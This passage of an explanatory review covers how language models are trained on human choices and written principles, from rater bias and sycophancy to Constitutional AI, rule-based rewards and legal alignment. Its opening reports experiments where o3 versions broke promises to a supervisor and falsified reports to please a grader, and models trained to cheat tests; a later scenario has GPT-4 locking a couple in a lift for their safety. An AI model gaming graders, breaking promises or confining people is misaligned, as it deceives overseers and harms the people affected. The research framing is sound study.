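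They then replaced programming style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other set the roles were reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then complete a task that required it. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

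To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four sets of tasks it wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader in the model trained to please users. It also gave higher readings for two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. For one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

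The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. The researchers adjusted the method many times before it worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, they could not tell whether that model was indifferent to the grader or the method had failed. The grader in the documents was an automatic program that scores code, so the experiment doesn't show whether training against a reward model built from raters' choices has the same effect. If it does, a language model could learn to look for answers that raters wrongly approve of.

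### What choices capture that guidelines leave out

The main argument for learning from choices is that people recognise good work more easily than they can describe it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2.8 million texts and 317 million real judgments, including votes on jokes, decisions about academic papers and the acceptance of software changes. For each of 42 tasks, it compared two models. One could use only written criteria and automatic checks, and the other also learned directly from the texts and people's choices.

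Each model's score is how often it ranked a text that people had chosen above one they had not, where guessing gives 50%. For example, if the criteria score 66% and the full model 76%, the criteria capture 16 of the 26 percentage points above guessing, or about 62% of what the full model can predict. Criteria captured at least 85% in software, mathematics, journalism and law, though less on some individual tasks, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Finding more criteria or using better models to apply them did not close the gap.

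When the two models disagreed about which of several papers would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, it was right 1.4 times as often. Two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did. They often mentioned clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea, but found these qualities hard to define.

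This is good evidence that choices contain information missing from written criteria, but it doesn't show that all of that information is worth learning. The test counts a prediction as right when it matches what people chose. At St George's, the panel's treatment of foreign surnames would also have predicted its choices better than any published admissions criteria. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant influences, such as the time of a post, but people can only remove influences they recognise as irrelevant. They also claim to have shown only that the other explanations they tested do not account for the gap, not that it consists of unspoken knowledge.

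### Remedies that keep the raters

Some developers train models on written principles instead of raters' choices, but developers can also improve the choices. The simplest way is to have several raters choose between each pair of answers and take the majority vote. This reduces noise but amplifies errors that raters share. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with a false belief, a majority of nine raters will prefer it 73% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority votes would learn a gap of about 1.0 between the two answers' scores, compared with 0.41 if it learned from each rater's choice separately.

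Who the raters are may matter more. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models will be more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own messages, because those people share the misconceptions in the messages. They have not tested this, though it fits what happened with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. Afterward, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to an outcome target.

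Another approach is to estimate the raters' error and subtract it. Choices alone cannot reveal the error, since raters who pick a flattering answer may enjoy flattery or may believe that the answer is true, and Armstrong and Mindermann's limit on inferring aims from behaviour applies to them too. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a penalty λ (lambda) for agreeing with a false belief:

corrected score = score − λ

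In the example where 60% of raters prefer agreement, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the model's rate of agreement at its original 20%, however strongly training optimizes for reward. To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which beliefs are false, so this remedy adds a normative label to a descriptive one.

Other corrections target one feature at a time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost, which cut how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the training data by length and adds a term for length to the reward model's training. Fein and colleagues found the pattern in a reward model's internal numbers that distinguishes hesitant answers from direct ones, and removed it. This method reduced the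 biases for hesitation and length with little loss of accuracy, but it failed for sycophancy. A reward model should favour agreement when the user is right, and the researchers could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing this useful kind or causing other problems.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that penalizing length led to less accurate answers in an experiment with one dataset and one reward model. The paper suggests that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, which the reward model already penalized, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

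Expert raters are more likely to notice that a user is wrong. Their choices may also be easier to check, since Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured more of experts' selections than of crowds' votes. But experts can share errors too, as Cowgill warned. If a company picks experts who agree with its own researchers, the reward model will learn the researchers' mistakes along with their knowledge. OpenAI's expert testers did notice a problem with the GPT-4o update that users had missed. The company has since committed to blocking a launch on such evidence, even when user trials look good.

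## Written principles: training language models on rules instead of choices

Guidelines for raters affect a reward model only through the choices raters make after reading them. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used language models to judge answers against written rules, and these judgments replace some of the raters' choices.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in a policy memo that crowdworkers often reward evasive replies to unethical requests, although a chatbot that answered everything with "I can't answer that" would be useless. The company wanted to correct this shared error. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how it trained an assistant using a short list of principles, without any human labels for harm. Developers could then change the assistant's aims by editing the list instead of collecting new labels.

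He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, set out the procedure. The first phase goes as follows:

1. The developers take a model trained to be as helpful as possible, even with bad requests, and collect its answers to harmful ones.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, picked at random.
3. The original model revises the answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat several times, with a new principle each time.
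4. The developers train a new model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful conversations.

In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle. One principle favours whatever a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use it as in RLHF.

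*Constitutional AI* reports that crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm, and judged it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Both results measure what raters like, so they can't show how faithfully the assistant followed the principles.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, thought that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left the model too much discretion. At OpenAI, they had also seen that without precise instructions, some raters ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave an American suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. Developers often have to relabel the data to correct such an error.

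Their method starts from two written policies. One sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other states the right response to each category, which may be to comply, to refuse briefly or to refuse with sympathy. The researchers broke their description of a good response into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". For each answer, a language model called the grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The reward for the answer is then

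total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The reward model in this formula learned only from choices about helpfulness. To set the weights w, the researchers had a model write four answers to each request. For a request it should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The written rules rank the four, and each pair of unequal rank adds a penalty:

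max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

Suppose the reward model gives the forbidden answer 3 points and the perfect refusal 1. The penalty is 3, and it falls to zero once the weights shift the difference by 3 points, which puts the refusal 1 point ahead.

The grader produces factual labels, and a rule turns them into a verdict, as in the systems that enforce dress codes. The accuracy of the labels depends on the grader. In a test set, the largest grader judged about 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%. The method needed human labels only to tune the grader's instructions, and the researchers provided these themselves for 518 answers.

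For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on human safety labels for the same requests. The annotators had detailed guidelines and months of practice. Researchers on the team then judged each model's answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training data | Answers free of forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices about helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
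| The same, plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| The same, plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained on written rules scored higher on F1, which treats forbidden answers and needless refusals alike. A developer who thought one forbidden answer was as bad as five needless refusals would choose the model trained on human labels, at least if harmful and harmless requests were equally common. On 790 unsafe requests from a public collection, the rule-trained model avoided forbidden content 96.0% of the time, and the label-trained model did so 99.8% of the time.

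Part of the needless refusal came from the choice of examples. After its first round of training, the model trained on human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. The annotators had supplied too few examples in which a refusal ranked low, so the model didn't learn that refusing could be wrong. The researchers fixed the data before the comparison in the table. Bench-Capon's networks had failed in a similar way on the hospital benefit, because a network doesn't learn a condition from correct labels if the examples rarely test it.

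### Deliberative alignment

In both methods the text only produces labels or rewards, and the finished model never sees it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objects that such a model has to reconstruct the standard from examples. The company's alternative teaches the model the text itself:

1. Train a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in front of each request and have the model write its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that can see the policy filters the results.
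3. Delete the policy from these examples and train the model on them. To reproduce reasoning that refers to a missing text, the model has to learn what the text contains.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score answers.

In one example, a user asked in a simple letter code how to pay for a pornographic website without the police finding out. The model, o1, decoded the message, reasoned that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refused.

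OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) and at answering harmless requests. The company also reports that the training carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of safety case. That comparison is weaker evidence for written rules than the one by Mu and colleagues, because o1, unlike the other models, could reason at length before answering, which may explain part of the gain.

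The documents have since grown. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first published constitution for Claude (2023) borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and gave little guidance on handling conflicts between principles. The 2026 constitution is meant to provide that guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules in a "chain of command" and requires models to comply with applicable law. Developers use these documents to judge answers during training, and some models can also reason about them before responding.

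Companies write nearly all of these principles themselves. He and colleagues describe one exception, in which Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements, which the developers had to filter. For example, participants proposed that AI should accept people of all races and religions, that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, and that it must protect its own existence at all costs.

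### Moderating posts from the policy

Social media companies allow a closer comparison between rules and past decisions, because they have both a written policy and a record of what they removed or labelled. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that receives an instruction, the policy and a post, and returns a verdict, a probability and reasons for the verdict.

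Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. They gave some models the policy and gave others past decisions, consisting of ten typical posts for each label Bluesky uses and ten safe posts. Two of the researchers judged every test post under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts.

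| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 with the policy | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 with past decisions | 53% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 with the policy | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 with past decisions | 31% | 92% | 47% |
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 9% | 42% | 14% |
| Llama Guard with Bluesky's policy | 16% | 50% | 24% |
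| Llama 4 with Bluesky's policy | 30% | 83% | 44% |

For the best model, the policy and the past decisions worked equally well. The researchers judged only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, so a single post changes recall by about four percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little. Gemma 4 handled posts about 6.5 times faster with the policy than with the past decisions. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy's bare definitions of each label roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

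The models that saw past decisions found far more unsafe posts than Bluesky had. They could do this because the researchers had picked clear examples of each violation. A classifier trained on the whole record would also have learned from the unsafe posts Bluesky missed. The researchers judged about 35% of 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones to be unsafe, but all 1,000 count as acceptable in the record. Rambachan and Roth analyse this error in their third theorem.

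Llama Guard is a safety model that Meta built from Llama 4 and trained on a fixed list of harms. It did worse than Llama 4 even when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy, which suggests that training on one set of categories made it harder to steer with another. But Meta built it to check chatbot conversations, and nobody trained it on Bluesky's decisions, so the result doesn't show how well a classifier made for Bluesky would do.

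Written policies have their clearest advantage when the rules change. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) points out that without them, a new policy can require newly labelled data or further training. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) uses one model to summarise a post and another to apply the policy to the summary. A policy model trained on no real violations came within 0.2% of the F1 score of one trained on the full data. *Case as Judge* (2026) instead relies on precedents that moderators can edit. Its system finds similar past cases and decides by a vote of their labels, so moderators can adopt a new policy by changing the library of cases without changing the model. The researchers tested it on 50,000 posts, including 10,000 whose correct label changed with the policy, and found it effective before and after the change.

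### Whether the text settles the case

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, then the only detailed public specification. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write over 410,000 requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut computing costs by 50%, with no caveats. Twelve models responded to the requests. The researchers scored how strongly each response favoured each value and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement among the models.

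Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the specification. All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they had responded alike and in 9.7% of those where they had differed most. If five different responses all break the rules, there may be no response that satisfies every rule. The researchers found such conflicts between the instruction to assume that users have good intentions and the instructions to prevent harm. When a user asks for risky information that has a legitimate research use, helping can break the rules on harm, and refusing can break the rule on assuming good intentions.

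These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the requests to cause trouble. All five models could also fail because of a flaw in their shared training. In one case, they all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, because the specification requires models to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Someone who prioritized its requirement for factual accuracy would call the refusal correct.

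The judges disagreed as well. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48% of the responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found one in about 36%. Any two of them agreed on 68–77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42. One disputed response was a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 rated it acceptable because it contained nothing false, but Claude marked the omission as a violation of the rule about accuracy.

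He et al. adapted 56 rules from Claude's earlier constitution and had five open models judge whether real chatbot responses complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%. Even infrequent errors can often produce a dissenter. If each of five models independently strayed from an agreed answer 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in half of all cases. But random errors would affect every rule about equally, and the models disagreed much more often on the vaguest rules than on the rest.

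People don't necessarily agree more than models do. When two models applied Bluesky's policy and reached different verdicts, they also tended to rely on different parts of it. Two of the researchers independently judged which verdict was better in each case, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27).

### Principles do not apply themselves

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that longer lists of rules can't close this gap. Even a clear principle may not determine which facts of a case matter or how much weight it has against another principle. A person or model then has to make a further judgment, which the final label doesn't record. Buyl and colleagues measured raters' discretion and showed how often such judgments are needed in preference data. A dataset can therefore look as though it follows the principles when the people or models that applied them made many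 of the decisions themselves.

He et al. told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a couple asked to go to the lobby during an epidemic lockdown. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety, then released them because continued confinement might do more harm. The laws don't specify whether being locked in a lift counts as harm.

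When a language model makes such a judgment, it draws on its earlier training. It has learned what "harm" means from how people use the word, so a prejudice that most of them share can return when the model interprets a rule that doesn't mention it. Two findings suggest that earlier training affects how a model behaves under written rules. He and colleagues tested five models on cases where narrow and broad readings of a rule gave opposite results. Without instructions, all five favoured broad readings overall, but to different degrees, and most favoured narrow readings of a rule against toxicity and racism. A developer could therefore get a different assistant from the same constitution by changing the model that interprets it. When models that have learned a safety policy still behave unsafely, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes that behaviour to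 the base model.

Razeghi adds that ordinary tests can miss these judgments. Many tests have a model choose between two stored answers, but in use the model writes its own, which might be a question or a refusal. The failure rate in use can differ from the rate on stored answers by as much as the two sets of answers differ. If 30% of a model's replies are of a kind missing from the stored set, and the rest match it, these tests could miss up to 30 percentage points of failure.

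The text is still useful despite this objection. Bluesky's detailed rules changed what the models flagged and brought the better models closer to human judgment. But a developer who trains a model on a text is training it on some reader's understanding of that text, and has to check that reader as the city would check its officers.

### Methods borrowed from courts

Courts have always had to apply vague rules, and they have developed ways to limit the discretion involved. He and colleagues tried two of these on language models. The first was to tell the model how to interpret. They wrote 12 instructions based on legal theories and on canons of construction, the traditional maxims for reading statutes. One told the model to keep to the literal words, for instance, and another to follow the rule's purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

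D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. With five judges, D is 0 if all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

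The second method was to redraft the rule, as a government agency issues regulations to clarify a statute. One model judged cases under each of the 12 instructions, and another rewrote the rule to make the verdicts agree more often. The researchers' general formula also penalizes undesirable changes to the text, such as excessive length or editing. Without such a penalty, the best rule under the formula would be one like "answer in English", which hardly anyone could dispute but no longer protects anybody.

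Both methods reduced disagreement, but neither tests whether the verdicts are right. A developer who chooses the instruction that produces the most agreement may end up with a bad reading, since literal and purposive approaches can each be consistent and still give opposite results.

Precedent is a third method, and Caputo connects it with a long dispute in jurisprudence over how judges should decide cases. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should interpret past law in light of the principles that best justify it, a view Caputo pairs with Constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein emphasised reasoning by analogy from one concrete case to the next, which lets people agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. Caputo pairs this with case-based methods, in which a model consults a collection of decided examples. Caputo argues that alignment needs both approaches, because cases give principles a definite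 meaning and principles help to choose between rules that fit the cases equally well.

Precedents reintroduce past practice, including its mistakes. Unlike in ordinary imitation, though, people select the cases and can overrule them. A court that finds an old decision wrong stops following it, whereas a classifier trained on the archive gives that decision the same weight as any other.

Razeghi's answer is to record why one principle prevailed over another, as a judge does in an opinion, so that others can review the reasoning. Deliberative alignment produces something like this, since the model's written reasoning refers to the policy. Kolt et al. warn that such explanations often don't reliably explain what produced the output. A reviewer can still check whether the stated reason is a good reading of the rule, but can't assume that the model will decide the next case the same way. Courts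 also hear appeals and can strike down a rule for being too vague. He et al. found no equivalent in how developers train models on principles.

### Law as the source of the rules

In their survey of "legal alignment," Kolt and colleagues propose three ways to use law. A model could obey the laws that would bind a person doing the same task, so that a coding agent building a website would respect copyright. It could use legal methods to interpret its instructions. Or developers could copy legal structures, such as an agent's duty to stay within the authority a client has given and to ask when the instructions are unclear.

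Their main reason is legitimacy. A company writes its constitution largely in private, while legislators in a democracy answer to voters, and courts explain their decisions in public. Law is also much more detailed than any model specification because real disputes have tested it, and legislators can amend it when circumstances change.

Training a model to obey the law still leaves the developer many choices, such as which country's law applies when the user, the servers and the people affected are in different places. Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. The law does not address many important matters, so Kolt and colleagues treat obeying it as a minimum. They also hold that a well-designed model would refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. That exception requires a moral judgment from outside the law, and they acknowledge that a model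 free to choose which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law.

### Law as written or as enforced

Suppose a road has a speed limit of 30, but the police rarely stop anyone driving below 40. A self-driving car built to follow the written law would drive at 30, while one trained on the record of fines would drive at 39. The car's designers must choose between what Roscoe Pound called law in books and law in action. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators usually expect only partial enforcement. A car that never broke a traffic law might disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers quietly accept, such as speeding to a hospital in an emergency.

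But enforcement records mix several kinds of leniency. Some is part of the law, as when a court accepts that an emergency justified an offence. Some is tolerance that most people would defend. The rest comes from understaffing or prejudice about whom to stop. A model trained on the records learns all of these together, so the second car would also learn to drive faster in neighbourhoods that the police seldom patrol, even though residents there have the same right to a safe street.

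A better starting point is the written law together with its recognised defences and the courts' published interpretations. Enforcement can then serve as evidence that a rule may be too strict, much as the Supreme Court used past sentences in reviewing the guidelines. But legislators relied on some slack when they wrote the law, and millions of machines that obey every rule exactly would remove it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the law may need amending for such machines. A legislature that wants cars to speed to hospitals would then have to write that exception into the law, including how fast the cars may go.
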